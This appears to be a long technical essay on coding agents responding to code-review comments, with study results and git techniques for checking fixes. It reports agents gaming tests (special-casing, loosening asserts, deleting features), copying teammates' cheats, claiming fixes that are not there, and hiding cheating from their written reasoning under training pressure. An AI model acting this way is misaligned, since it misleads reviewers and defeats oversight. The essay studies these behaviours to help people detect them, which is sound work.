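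These figures cannot show whether later attempts do harm, because the loop stops as soon as a task passes. In the infrastructure study, Agyekum and Santos measured every version. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% at the start to 83.1% after three repairs and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6% after five. They recommend stopping after the third repair. The fifth repair may not have caused the fall, since runs that passed every check had already finished and the hardest cases remained.

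Anyone who reports only the best score so far will miss a drop in later versions, since the best score can never go down. Agyekum and Santos found that earlier studies of infrastructure code all reported results this way. In a pull request, the project gets the version that somebody merges, which may not be the best one the agent wrote.

The limit of three or four attempts applies to each problem separately. If the reviewer finds a new defect in round six, the agent's next fix is its first attempt at that defect, and these studies give no reason to expect it to fail. If the agent has already tried four times to address the same concern, a fifth try with the same kind of feedback will probably add little.

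### Corrections that do not carry over to the next task

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *TellOnce* that reminding coding agents of earlier corrections helps them avoid repeating mistakes in new tasks, but that the agents still fail to follow many of them. The study drew on 32 long conversations between one user and coding agents over about two months, which contained 142 cases in which the agent had done something the user had corrected.

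They turned 19 of the cases into new tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent followed the user's preferences on things such as file cleanup, workflow and style. The task descriptions did not mention these preferences. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help, all drawn from the other 123 cases.

| Help the agent received | Checks satisfied | Average number out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
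| No rules | 31.6% | 9 |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% | 12 |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% | 16 |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% | 16 |
| Relevant rules compiled into checks | 70.1% | 20 |

The agents still violated 45% of the preferences when they were given all the rules. Giving them only the relevant rules made no real difference, so too much text does not seem to be the reason. Zhou and colleagues saw agents acknowledge a correction, or even repeat it in their plans, and then deliver work that ignored it. Some seemed to lose track of the rule during a long task, and others treated it as less important than finishing the job.

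One of the corrections was "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." A memory system can store this as a note that the user likes debug files removed. The agent may read the note at the start, create a debug file an hour later, and finish without rereading the note. A compiled rule also specifies when it applies and what counts as a violation. Here, a checking program looks for leftover files at the end of the task, so the agent does not have to remember the rule at the right moment.

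The improvement from 54.0% to 70.1% means that about five more of the 29 checks passed, and the checks cover a single user's preferences. Three in ten preferences were still violated. Some improvement was to be expected because the compiled rules test much the same behaviour as the final score.

Zhou and colleagues then built a system that learns such rules from conversations. It first determines whether a correction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task, but "in this project, do not add new dependencies" should become a rule. A few lines of code can check some rules, such as a limit on reply length. A language model checks rules that need interpretation. If the system cannot produce a reliable check for a clear rule, it shows the rule to the agent as text.

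They tested this system on two sets of tasks, with simulated users and three newer models. The benefit of the checks depended on the tasks. On ClawArena, where agents work with information that changes over time, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 55.5% of its responses when it had the relevant rules as text. Adding checks and requests for revision lowered this to 39.2%. On travel-planning tasks, the text alone had already reduced violations to 14.1%, and the checks lowered them only to 12.6%.

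Neither of those tests involved code. In a separate test, the system learned from feedback on 60 coding tasks and then attempted 49 others. The quality score of GPT-5.6 Sol's first answers rose from 37.0 to 38.6, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36.4 to 38.2. These gains are small, perhaps because much of the feedback on one programming task does not apply to the next. A rule about debug files can apply to every task, but a comment about a discount function helps with vouchers only if the agent recognizes, or has learned as a rule, that both are percentages that need limits.

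## Why agents respond this way

Suppose the agent responds to the comment on the shop's discount function by blocking discounts above 100 but still allowing negative ones. It may have made the shortest edit that seemed to satisfy the request. The comment may have been unclear about which rule applied or how broadly. The agent may have changed something just because somebody complained. Or its training may have taught it to satisfy the checks it can see, and no visible test used a negative discount.

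The diff is the same in all four cases, but over many reviews the explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shortest edit | Deletions where the flagged code is new and nothing else depends on it, and few large rewrites |
| Missing rule or scope | Many more repairs once a comment gives the rule and the place, except where the code already reveals the defect |
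| Deference to criticism | Edits after mistaken complaints as well as correct ones |
| Training on visible checks | Shortcuts wherever passing a check is easier than doing the task, and fewer of them when training penalises shortcuts |

The explanations are compatible, and one edit can have several causes.

### The shortest edit

Wynter offers this explanation for deletions. It fits the fact that they usually occurred in new files and declined once the checker reported missing files. It also fits many partial fixes, in which the agent follows the narrowest reading of the comment and corrects only the reviewer's example.

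The explanation that agents avoid effort does not fit cases where they do too much. GPT-5.4 added 60 lines where one changed line would have done, and Sonnet restructured eight files to deal with three comments. Effort could still matter if it means understanding the code rather than typing it, because writing a new function can be easier than finding out why the old one fails. None of these experiments measured that kind of effort.

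### What the comment leaves out

An agent can't follow a rule it doesn't know about. Working alone, Wynter's three models repaired defects visible in the code in 44 of 45 runs, but they repaired violations of architectural and process rules, which the code does not reveal, in only 37 of 135. When CodeAssure told the models where each repair was needed and what it should achieve, that number rose to 121. Some of the increase comes from the deletion check and the second session, and all these counts are from before the build check. Still, the difference between the two kinds of defect is what we would expect if the models didn't know the rules.

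A report can also look complete but send the agent to the wrong place. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, used Python, JavaScript and PHP versions of a web application for running courses. Together, the three versions failed 26 security tests. For each failure, ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each wrote a report explaining the problem and planning a repair, then wrote a patch.

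Every report contained a plan, but only 16 of the 52 first patches made the test pass. In 32 of the 36 failures, the model had tried to repair the wrong part of the program. GLM-5's JavaScript reports named two files on average, yet only 3 of the 13 patches worked. After a second attempt, the total rose to 40 of 52, but three ordinary tests that had passed before now failed. For the second attempt, the model had the test results and sometimes code it had not been given the first time, and Cheng's figures don't separate the effects of the two.

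Cheng observes that vague reports lead to edits that spread across files and interfaces. In later rounds, agents undo side effects or chase new symptoms, and the original cause remains. This is an interpretation of the runs, since Cheng did not count the files each patch changed or compare vague reports with precise ones.

According to Cheng, a usable report says where the problem is, how to trigger it, and what the correct behaviour is. "Validate the input" gives none of these for the shop's discount function. A better comment would be: "`discounted(50, 120)` returns -10. Any percentage below 0 or above 100 should raise an error, here and in the voucher function." The last phrase sets the scope of the fix, which the agent would otherwise have to guess. Making a comment longer is no substitute for including these details, as Imbue's long comments led to larger edits than its summaries did.

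Giving agents a complete set of rules does not ensure that they follow them. Zhou and colleagues' agents violated 45% of a user's preferences even when given all the rules.

### Giving way to criticism

An agent that defers to criticism will also edit correct code when a reviewer wrongly objects to it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this on five Gemini models from Google, where Bui works. In one set of tasks, SWE-Interact, an agent worked on a code repository while a simulated user sent it messages. Some were mistaken complaints that named no failing case, roughly "No, that's wrong. Redo it."

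Four of the models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of these complaints. Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets, reduced these rates to between 23% and 50%. The fifth and smallest model, 3.5 Flash-Lite, got slightly worse.

| Gemini model | Unnecessary edits, standard | Unnecessary edits, with the method | Tasks passed, standard | Tasks passed, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 59.1% | 45% | 20% |
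| 3.5 Flash | 56.0% | 25.0% | 20% | 15% |
| 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 45.5% | 45% | 25% |
| 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 50.0% | 55% | 70% |
| 4.0 Argon | 57.9% | 22.9% | 30% | 35% |

Fewer needless edits did not reliably mean more finished tasks, since the pass rate fell for three of the five models. The samples are small, and the rise for 3.8 Flash, from 11 to 14 tasks out of 20, could easily be chance. Most of the needless edits also did little damage. With the standard agent, 3.8 Flash broke the requirement in question after 1 of 20 mistaken complaints and 4.0 Argon after 3 of 38.

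The method has the agent list its main claims about the code before it reads the user's reply. For each claim, such as "a discount of 120 raises an error", the agent records the evidence and a probability that the claim is true. It also lists approaches the user has rejected, so that it doesn't try them again. When a complaint arrives, the agent looks up the claims it concerns. If it gave those claims a high probability and the complaint is vague, it keeps the code and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it runs a test first. It changes the code only where the probability is low or the test shows an error.

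In another experiment, Bui found that the timing of the record made a large difference. The five models received criticism of finished reports and calculations. Without a record, they spoiled 41 of 75 correct drafts after mistaken criticism. They spoiled 34 when they wrote the record after reading the criticism, and 9 when they wrote it before. In all three conditions, they corrected 23 or 24 of 25 incorrect drafts. The same questions had less effect once the model had read the criticism, which is good evidence that criticism itself changes how a model judges its work.

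A separate test on code patches supports the same conclusion. A bare complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. Such a complaint shows an agent that somebody is unhappy but doesn't help it identify what is wrong, so the agent may well edit the wrong thing. That would explain cosmetic changes and edits to code nobody had questioned, though Bui did not classify the edits this way.

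### Why firmness is not a cure

An agent told to stand firm unless it receives new evidence may leave correct bug reports unaddressed. Bui tested this instruction on 17 tasks in which the user sent mostly correct bug reports while 3.5 Flash was still writing the code. The firm agent made no edit after 6 of 11 correct reports, and an agent that reviewed its own work before replying ignored 7 of 10. The standard agent edited the code after all 14 of its correct reports, and the agent with the written record did so after all 11.

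An agent given a general instruction to be firm defends unfinished code as strongly as tested code. It also has to decide whether a complaint counts as new evidence after reading it, when its judgement has already shifted. A list of separate claims lets the agent defend the parts it has tested and concede the rest.

However, an edit does not always repair the defect. The standard agent responded to every correct report, but the number of tasks that passed rose only from 3 to 6 of 17. The agent with the record made the same gain.

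The record does not remove the trade-off either. In another experiment, agents submitted finished patches and then received a complaint about one requirement. A hidden test determined whether the complaint was correct. With the record, a smaller share of mistaken complaints led to damage in all four models tested, but a larger share of correct complaints led to no edit. For 3.8 Flash, the share of correct complaints left without an edit rose from 4 of 24 to 10 of 26. A team that uses the record would have to watch for ignored comments as well as needless edits.

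### Bugs that are not there

Agents also change correct code when nobody has criticised it, so deference to a reviewer can't be the whole explanation. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked two models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not. Each model edited the code, then received the result as if for the first time, and continued until it reported no more bugs or began to repeat itself.

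The researchers measured how often a single step made a correct program incorrect (the damage rate) and how often it made an incorrect program correct (the repair rate). The table gives both rates. In these runs the models always produced their most probable output.

| Model and type of edit | Correct program damaged, per step | Incorrect program repaired, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one fix at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
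| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one fix at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Damage was more frequent than repair in every row. The full results for these settings include one exception: in whole-file editing of programs that started out incorrect, Gemini repaired 10.1% per step and damaged 7.3% of those that had become correct.

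The models often made a change, removed it, and made it again. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. Similar recurrences happen in code review, but the design makes them more likely here, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and has no record of earlier versions, will repeat the cycle forever once it returns to any earlier version. Cycles were more common when the model could make only one fix at a time, perhaps because it could not adjust the rest of the program to match.

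Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-7B for the source of the false alarms. They asked it whether each program had a bug, then averaged its internal activity separately for programs where it confidently answered yes and programs where it confidently answered no. The difference between the two averages gave them a "buggy code" signal, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model ran.

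Weakening the signal stopped the model from editing, which left the correct programs intact but meant that it no longer fixed any of the incorrect ones. Strengthening the signal made the model edit slightly more, and it often tried to replace code that wasn't in the file. The signal therefore tracks whether the model represents the code as having a bug, and that representation was often wrong. The signal might also control more generally whether the model edits, since weakening it suppressed both useful and needless edits.

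These results support the idea that some needless edits happen because the model mistakes correct code for a bug and makes a real attempt to fix it. Asking the model to find bugs probably encourages this, as Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments with already-fixed bugs suggest. But both models are small and old, and neither could run tests, so their damage rates don't show how often a current coding agent would damage code in a repository.

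### What training rewards

Much of the training of coding agents is reinforcement learning that uses test results as the reward. The model attempts a task, a program runs tests on the finished code, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, calls such tests a proxy for what people want.

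The tests check only the final code. If an agent passes them by handling the tested inputs as special cases, it gets the same reward as an agent that solved the problem, and training reinforces the shortcut. A faulty task can also cause a correct solution to fail. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the instructions or required a typo in the output.

The team reviewed how a Qwen-Turbo model behaved on its training tasks, of which it solved 60%. In 30% of its attempts, the model fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see, and 52% of those attempts succeeded. Attempts in which the model tampered with the tests succeeded 47% of the time. Only looking for the answer elsewhere was associated with above-average success. Attempts in which the model retrieved parts of an existing solution succeeded 72% of the time.

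The overfitting was common, but the figures don't show whether it helped, because a model may resort to shortcuts mainly on tasks it can't solve.

The effect of changing the training is more persuasive. The Qwen Team removed tasks with unreliable tests and added a monitor that checked how the agent reached its answer. On three variants of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks the model solved through a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Since training can evidently suppress shortcuts, it is plausible that training on test results alone encourages them, though none of these tasks involved a reviewer's comment.

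### Tests that no honest answer can pass

On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell a shortcut from a poor solution. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, avoided this problem by altering coding tasks so that models could pass the tests only by cheating. It reported that the leading models of the time cheated often, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

Later results do not support a simple link with strength. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on a similar task, while several OpenAI models cheated readily under some conditions. The paper also cites an experiment with the opposite ranking, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5.

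Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the test, or submit correct code and accept the failure. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, made agents much more likely to cheat. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it. Both groups had an empty record of earlier work.

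In other experiments, the record showed what teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, marked as such, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat (34%) still cheated.

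Vaid considers two reasons why cheating spreads. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. They may also copy the cheat because it was the only code they could see that passed the faulty test. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see how it was done. The same could happen in a pull request, where the agent writing the next revision can still see rejected approaches in old commits and threads.

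The comparison with code review is limited because Vaid's honest agents could not pass, whereas a sound review comment has a correct answer. The experiments also changed only what already trained models read, so they show how the prospect of acceptance affects an agent but not how it acquired the tendency. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this.

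### When a superficial response amounts to gaming

In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sense, an agent can game a check whatever its reasons. People who accuse an agent of gaming a review usually mean something stronger, which depends on three premises:

1. The edit clears the check.
2. The agent understands what the reviewer wants.
3. The agent chooses the edit because it clears the check.

The first premise has the best evidence. Wynter's agents cleared defects by deleting features, and on GitHub a cosmetic edit is enough to make a comment outdated. But the premise is false for many superficial responses. Qwen3 Coder Flash gained nothing when it resubmitted code that had just failed, because the code failed the same tests again. Confusion or a lack of ability explains the resubmission better than strategy.

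The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Vaid's instructions stated the rule, so the agents that cheated had at least been shown it. One of the agents that Wang and Zhang describe remarked in its reasoning that its solution arguably broke the requirement, but used the solution anyway. The evidence is much weaker for Wynter's deletions. The findings stated the goal of each repair, but an agent could read that goal without realising that the feature had to stay. Haiku apparently didn't know that three more calls were broken. If so, it hadn't understood the request and couldn't have been evading it.

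The third premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns the cause of a choice. Vaid's experiments come closest, since they showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. The prospect of acceptance therefore influenced some of the agents. The 68% suggests that many would have copied the cheat without that prospect, perhaps because they had a working example and nothing better to try.

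Wynter's deletion check is inconclusive for code review. An agent that receives a report of a missing file learns both that deletion won't pass and that somebody wants the file. Either piece of information could lead to fewer deletions.

If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that is only weak evidence that it had none. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analogous case from model training. In a small training run, separate from any production model, the training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

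The Google case shows that a model can stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. It doesn't involve review comments or show that agents hide their motives from reviewers.

A better test of the third premise would give two groups of agents the same comment and tell both that the feature has to stay. It would tell only one group that a program will accept any revision that removes the flagged lines. If that group deleted the feature more often, it could hardly be because they misunderstood what the reviewer wanted.

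## Signs in the diff, the reply and the revision history

When an agent pushes a new revision, the diff, the agent's reply and the earlier revisions often contain signs that the defect may remain. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer needs a quick way to check whether the defect is fixed.

### Seven signs and how to check them

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
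| The fix only deletes lines | The code was unnecessary, or other code now does its job | Read the task description and try the feature |
| Tests have disappeared or become looser | The required behaviour has changed, or the old test was wrong | Run the old tests on the new code and ask about each failure |
| A file is empty, or only imports and comments remain | The contents have moved to another file | Search for the names of the missing functions, then try the feature |
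| The cited line is repaired, but similar lines are not | Bad input can't reach the other lines | Search for the same pattern and try the bad input in each place |
| The reply says "fixed", but no change matches | The fix is in another file or an earlier commit | Ask which commit contains it and repeat the reviewer's example |
| The code matches a revision the reviewer rejected | The requirement has changed since then | Repeat the example that led to the rejection |
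| The new test also passes on the old code | The test protects something that already worked | Look for another test that fails on the old code and passes on the new |

A loosened test can look like routine maintenance. One of the bad revisions of the shop's discount function cut off fractions of a cent, so a price that should have been 10.62 became 10.61. A test for that price would fail, and the agent could make it pass like this:

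```diff
-    assert discounted(12.49, 15) == 10.62
+    assert discounted(12.49, 15) < 12.49
```

The new test accepts any price below the original one. If the shop had decided to round prices down, the test should have changed to expect 10.61. The reviewer can find such edits by running the old tests on the new code. In the reviewer's own copy, `git restore --source=<earlier revision> -- tests/` brings back the old test files. Each test that now fails points to a change in behaviour that the agent should be able to justify.

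A text search is often enough to show that a repair stopped at the cited line. In the shop, `git grep percent` lists every line containing the word "percent", including those in the voucher function, which lacks the same limit. In Wynter's experiment, a search for the function's name would have led Haiku to the three broken calls it missed.

### Replies that do not match the code

An agent's claim to have fixed something is weak evidence that it did, and several studies have checked such claims against the code. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 16 everyday tasks, mostly in Java projects. A language model played the user twice for each task, once as a relaxed person and once as a mildly rude one, for a total of 32 sessions per agent. Another model, GPT-5.4, then read the complete record of each session, including the commands the agent ran and the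 final state of the files.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 5 of the 32 reviews found that the final code was unusable or contradicted the outcome the agent claimed. Seven more reviews criticised unreliable checking or reporting. In some of those sessions, the agent claimed in its final report that the tests had passed, although the record showed failed build checks. The results passed automated checks in 23 of the 32 sessions, but the reviewing model judged only 11 results fit for purpose.

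The group of five also includes code that was simply unusable, so these figures are not a rate of false reports. Podivilov and colleagues ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview twelfth of 17 combinations of model and agent program, so better agents probably do less of this. They had not yet formally tested how well the reviewing model agrees with people.

Real users run into the same problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In one, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

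Baumann and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Users of Claude Code pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, but that figure includes users who corrected a misunderstanding, changed their instructions or rejected working code. A language model identified the pushback, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 100 messages. The data may also omit sessions that users abandoned without committing any code.

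Transluce, a research organisation cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% is much higher, probably in good part because it covers any false or unsupported claim in a work report.

### Performance fixes that were run again

Claims about speed are easier to test than most because anyone with both versions of the code can time them. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents said they had made a program faster or less wasteful. The researchers drew 30 rejected pull requests that reported a measurement and managed to run 23. They counted a claim as holding up if the improvement was at least half as large as the agent had stated. Six claims held up, four partly held up and 13 did not hold up at all.

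In two of the 23 cases, the code did not contain the change the agent described. One description said the agent had split a program's build output into smaller pieces, but the build produced exactly the same files as before. A reviewer could have discovered this by looking for the described change in the diff.

A diff can also contain code that resembles the described fix but has no effect. The owner of the audio project wavesurfer.js used Codex to write a change meant to save the data behind a sound display so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks incoming audio against a saved copy but never saves one, so the program still recomputes the data each time. The owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening the pull request, without a comment.

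The researchers also tested 30 merged fixes, with more repetitions and stricter rules. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior in a way their descriptions did not mention. One faster search through a list of keys failed to find a key inserted in descending order.

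*Merged, Not Measured* warns against comparing the two groups. The researchers chose the merged fixes because they changed a test and were easy to run, and in 16 of the 23 rejected cases an AI agent had made up the test workload. Neither group is a random sample. The cases do show that a specific number in a description may have no support in the code, and that merging a fix doesn't mean anyone has checked the number.

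The tests that came with the merged fixes would not have helped much, because in 17 of the 28 cases where they could be run on the old code, they passed there too. In another project, rsbuild, Copilot added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

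Sometimes a reviewer can expose a weak claim just by asking the agent about it. In a graphics mod for the game Skyrim, Copilot claimed that storing certain data would save work on every frame. When a reviewer asked what this saved in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request was closed four hours after it had opened.

### A reversion that the latest diff does not show

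A rejected approach is hard to recognise when it returns, because a diff marks it as new code like any other. Suppose an agent opens a pull request that adds delivery costs to the shop. The first revision, r1, looks up the price for the customer's country:

```python
def delivery_cost(country):
    return PRICES.get(country, 0)
```

The `0` is the price for any country missing from the list. The reviewer objects that customers there would get free delivery and asks for an error instead. At r2, the agent changes the second line to `return PRICES[country]`, which raises an error for an unknown country. The reviewer tries it, resolves the thread and asks for an express service at double the price. The agent pushes r3:

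```diff
-def delivery_cost(country):
-    return PRICES[country]
+def delivery_cost(country, express=False):
+    cost = PRICES.get(country, 0)
+    return cost * 2 if express else cost
```

The rejected lookup is back, but the reviewer expected these lines to change and is checking whether the express price is right. At r4, the agent adds the delivery cost to the checkout page, which is in a different file. What the reviewer learns about `delivery_cost` now depends on which revisions the diff compares:

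| Comparison | What the diff contains |
|---|---|
| r3 with r4 | Nothing about the function, which did not change |
| Main version with r4 | The whole function as new code |
| r2 with r4 | `PRICES[country]` removed, `PRICES.get(country, 0)` added |

GitHub lets reviewers display only the changes since their last review, which after r4 gives the first comparison. The second comparison includes the faulty line but doesn't mark it as one the reviewer has already rejected. The reviewer can see that the agent has undone the repair by comparing r4 with r2, the revision at which they confirmed it. They need to know which revision that was, so it helps to write its identifier in the thread when closing the thread.

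A reviewer who remembers the rejected code can also search the history for it:

```
$ git log --oneline --reverse -S'PRICES.get(country, 0)' main..HEAD
4b2c1d0 Add delivery cost
91d0c3e Reject unknown countries
a83f5c6 Add express delivery
```

The `-S` option lists the commits that changed how many times a piece of text occurs in a file, and `main..HEAD` limits the search to this branch. Here the first commit added the text, the second removed it and the third restored it. The commit for r4 is missing from the list because it did not add or remove the text. Searching for the repaired line, `PRICES[country]`, would list the second and third commits, which added and removed it.

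This search matches only the exact text, so it would have missed the third commit if the agent had written `PRICES.get(country, 0.0)` at r3. The option `-G'PRICES\.get'` is broader because it lists every commit that adds or removes a line matching the pattern. Neither search finds the same mistake written differently, such as `if country not in PRICES: return 0`. The reviewer has to call the function with an unknown country to catch that.

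### When the agent has rewritten the branch

Searching the branch also fails if the old commits are no longer on it. An agent may rewrite its commits, for instance to rebase onto the latest main branch or squash several small commits, and then force-push the result. GitHub records the force-push on the pull request's page, with the identifiers of the last commit before and after it.

Suppose the delivery branch had three commits, for the delivery cost, the error for unknown countries and the checkout page. While moving them onto the latest main version, the agent runs into a conflict and drops the second one. The command `git range-diff` compares the old series with the new:

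```
$ git range-diff main old-tip new-tip
1:  4b2c1d0 = 1:  8e7f3a2 Add delivery cost
2:  91d0c3e < -:  ------- Reject unknown countries
3:  e60a7b5 = 2:  c5a9e44 Show delivery cost at checkout
```

`old-tip` and `new-tip` stand for the two identifiers from the pull request's page. Git pairs each old commit with the new commit that most resembles it. It marks a pair with `=` if both commits make the same change. If they differ, it marks the pair with `!` and prints the difference. A commit found only in the old series gets a `<`, and one found only in the new series gets a `>`. In this example, the commit that rejected unknown countries has no match in the new series, so the reviewer can ask where it went.

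An ordinary diff between the old and new branches would also show the loss, but mixed in with everything other people had changed on the main branch in the meantime. `git range-diff` is little use if the agent has combined all its commits into one, because the old commits may have no good match. In that case it is easier to compare the function itself with the version the reviewer accepted.

### What a resolved thread measures

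The state of a thread is easy to count, so studies often use it to measure whether developers acted on a comment. Cynthia and colleagues took it from GitHub's data, which also record who marked each thread as resolved. These are their results for the comments of three AI reviewers:

| AI reviewer | Comments | Resolved | Rate | Resolved by the pull request's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 33,265 | 72.9% | 29,108 |
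| Cursor | 6,778 | 4,554 | 67.2% | 2,714 |
| Codex | 2,267 | 1,242 | 54.8% | 866 |

Pull request authors closed about 84% of the resolved threads, so a resolved thread usually means that the person responsible for the code considers the matter settled.

AI agents also close threads. Cynthia and colleagues left out comments that an AI agent had resolved because they wanted to study only human judgement. Their totals imply that there were 1,627 of these, about 4% of all resolved comments. An agent that can close a thread about its own code is in the same position as any other author, except that it may do so seconds after pushing the revision.

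An unresolved thread is hardly more informative. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 93% had no reply, so those threads don't show whether the developer had fixed the problem, disagreed or never read the comment. Developers resolved or explicitly accepted 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6% of the others, perhaps because such a change takes less work to adopt.

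The period these rates cover is unclear. Cynthia and colleagues give December 2023 as their cut-off for pull requests, but they also say the newest agent they set out to study appeared in December 2024. The rates describe how developers treat AI reviewers, so they can't be used to estimate how often a coding agent fixes what a reviewer objects to.

Since September 2026, the overview comment in each Copilot code review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can also let Copilot formally approve pull requests across a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. This option is off by default.

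A favourable assessment is a model's opinion of the pull request and doesn't show that the agent fixed the defect in any particular thread. In a repository that allows formal approval, the green tick beside a pull request may come from Copilot, so a reviewer who relies on it should check who gave it.

### Which signs predict anything

To test a sign properly, researchers would have to collect many revisions, record which ones show it, and independently determine which ones repaired the defect. For most of the signs in the table, none of these studies has done this. Reviewers watch for loosened tests, similar lines left unrepaired, and reappearing code because each is plausibly linked to a bad fix and easy to check. How often these signs are false alarms is unknown.

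The evidence for missing files as a sign is somewhat stronger, since Wynter's agents removed fewer features once a checker reported them. Alenezi measured the error of another sign, the "outdated" label on a comment.

A larger share of deleted lines predicts that a fix will be merged, but it doesn't predict whether the fix works. In *Merged, Not Measured*, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged performance fixes and 15% in rejected ones. The difference held separately for Copilot, Codex and Devin. In 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes, the merged ones had a larger share of deletions. Maintainers may prefer a fix that replaces existing code to one that adds a layer on top of it.

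All of these findings are about whether fixes were merged, and nine of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers ran brought no gain. The researchers did not examine whether fixes with more deletions worked better. These averages are also weak evidence about fixes that consist only of deletions, which are a special case.

A relevant test did not predict success either. Nine of the 30 merged fixes came with a test that checked performance, and three of those nine delivered the improvement, compared with 15 of the 21 without such a test. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that tests do harm. But a reviewer can't take a performance test in the diff as evidence that the program has become faster.

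The number of commits has the clearest link with later repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days in *Who Finishes the Job?*. For 22.9% of the merges, they found at least one later pull request that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. People and a language model then judged whether each later pull request corrected something the first had introduced, and 4.5% of the merges turned out to have needed such a fix.

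Across all repositories, pull requests that later needed a fix had about as many commits as the rest. But projects use commits differently, which can hide a pattern. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository and controlled for the number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. Those with ten times as many comments and reviews had 2.4 times the odds, and the time spent under review made no significant difference.

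Most agent pull requests have only a few commits, so a tenfold difference is extreme. By the same estimate, a pull request with twice as many commits has about 1.7 times the odds of needing a fix. If a typical pull request in a project has a 4.5% chance of needing a fix within the month, one with ten times the commits has a chance of about 22%, which is still fairly low.

A difficult task needs more commits and is also easier to get wrong, so the link doesn't show that extra commits cause defects. An agent may also make several commits before anyone comments, so the number of commits isn't the number of review rounds. The method misses defects that nobody noticed within 30 days or that somebody repaired in a different file, so the true rates are probably higher. Half of the fixes it found came in the first week, and the agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of them.

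## Checking each concern again at every revision

A reviewer can run the code to find out whether a defect is still there. Doing this by hand for every comment at every revision takes too long, but a program can do it after somebody has turned each comment into checks. The checks have to cover what the reviewer meant, and someone has to run them again when the code they depend on changes.

### From a comment to a set of witnesses

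The comment on `parse_quantity` gave an example, `'-3'`, and a rule, that non-positive quantities must raise an error. Three short checks cover both:

```python
def test_reviewers_example():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_quantity('-3')

def test_zero():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_quantity('0')

def test_ordinary_quantity():
    assert parse_quantity('7') == 7
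```

The checks with `pytest.raises` pass only if the call raises the error. Zero is on the boundary of the rule, where an agent that corrects only the reviewer's example is likely to go wrong. The check on `'7'` already passes on the original code, so it can't reveal the defect, but it does catch a change that makes the function reject everything, which would pass the other two checks.

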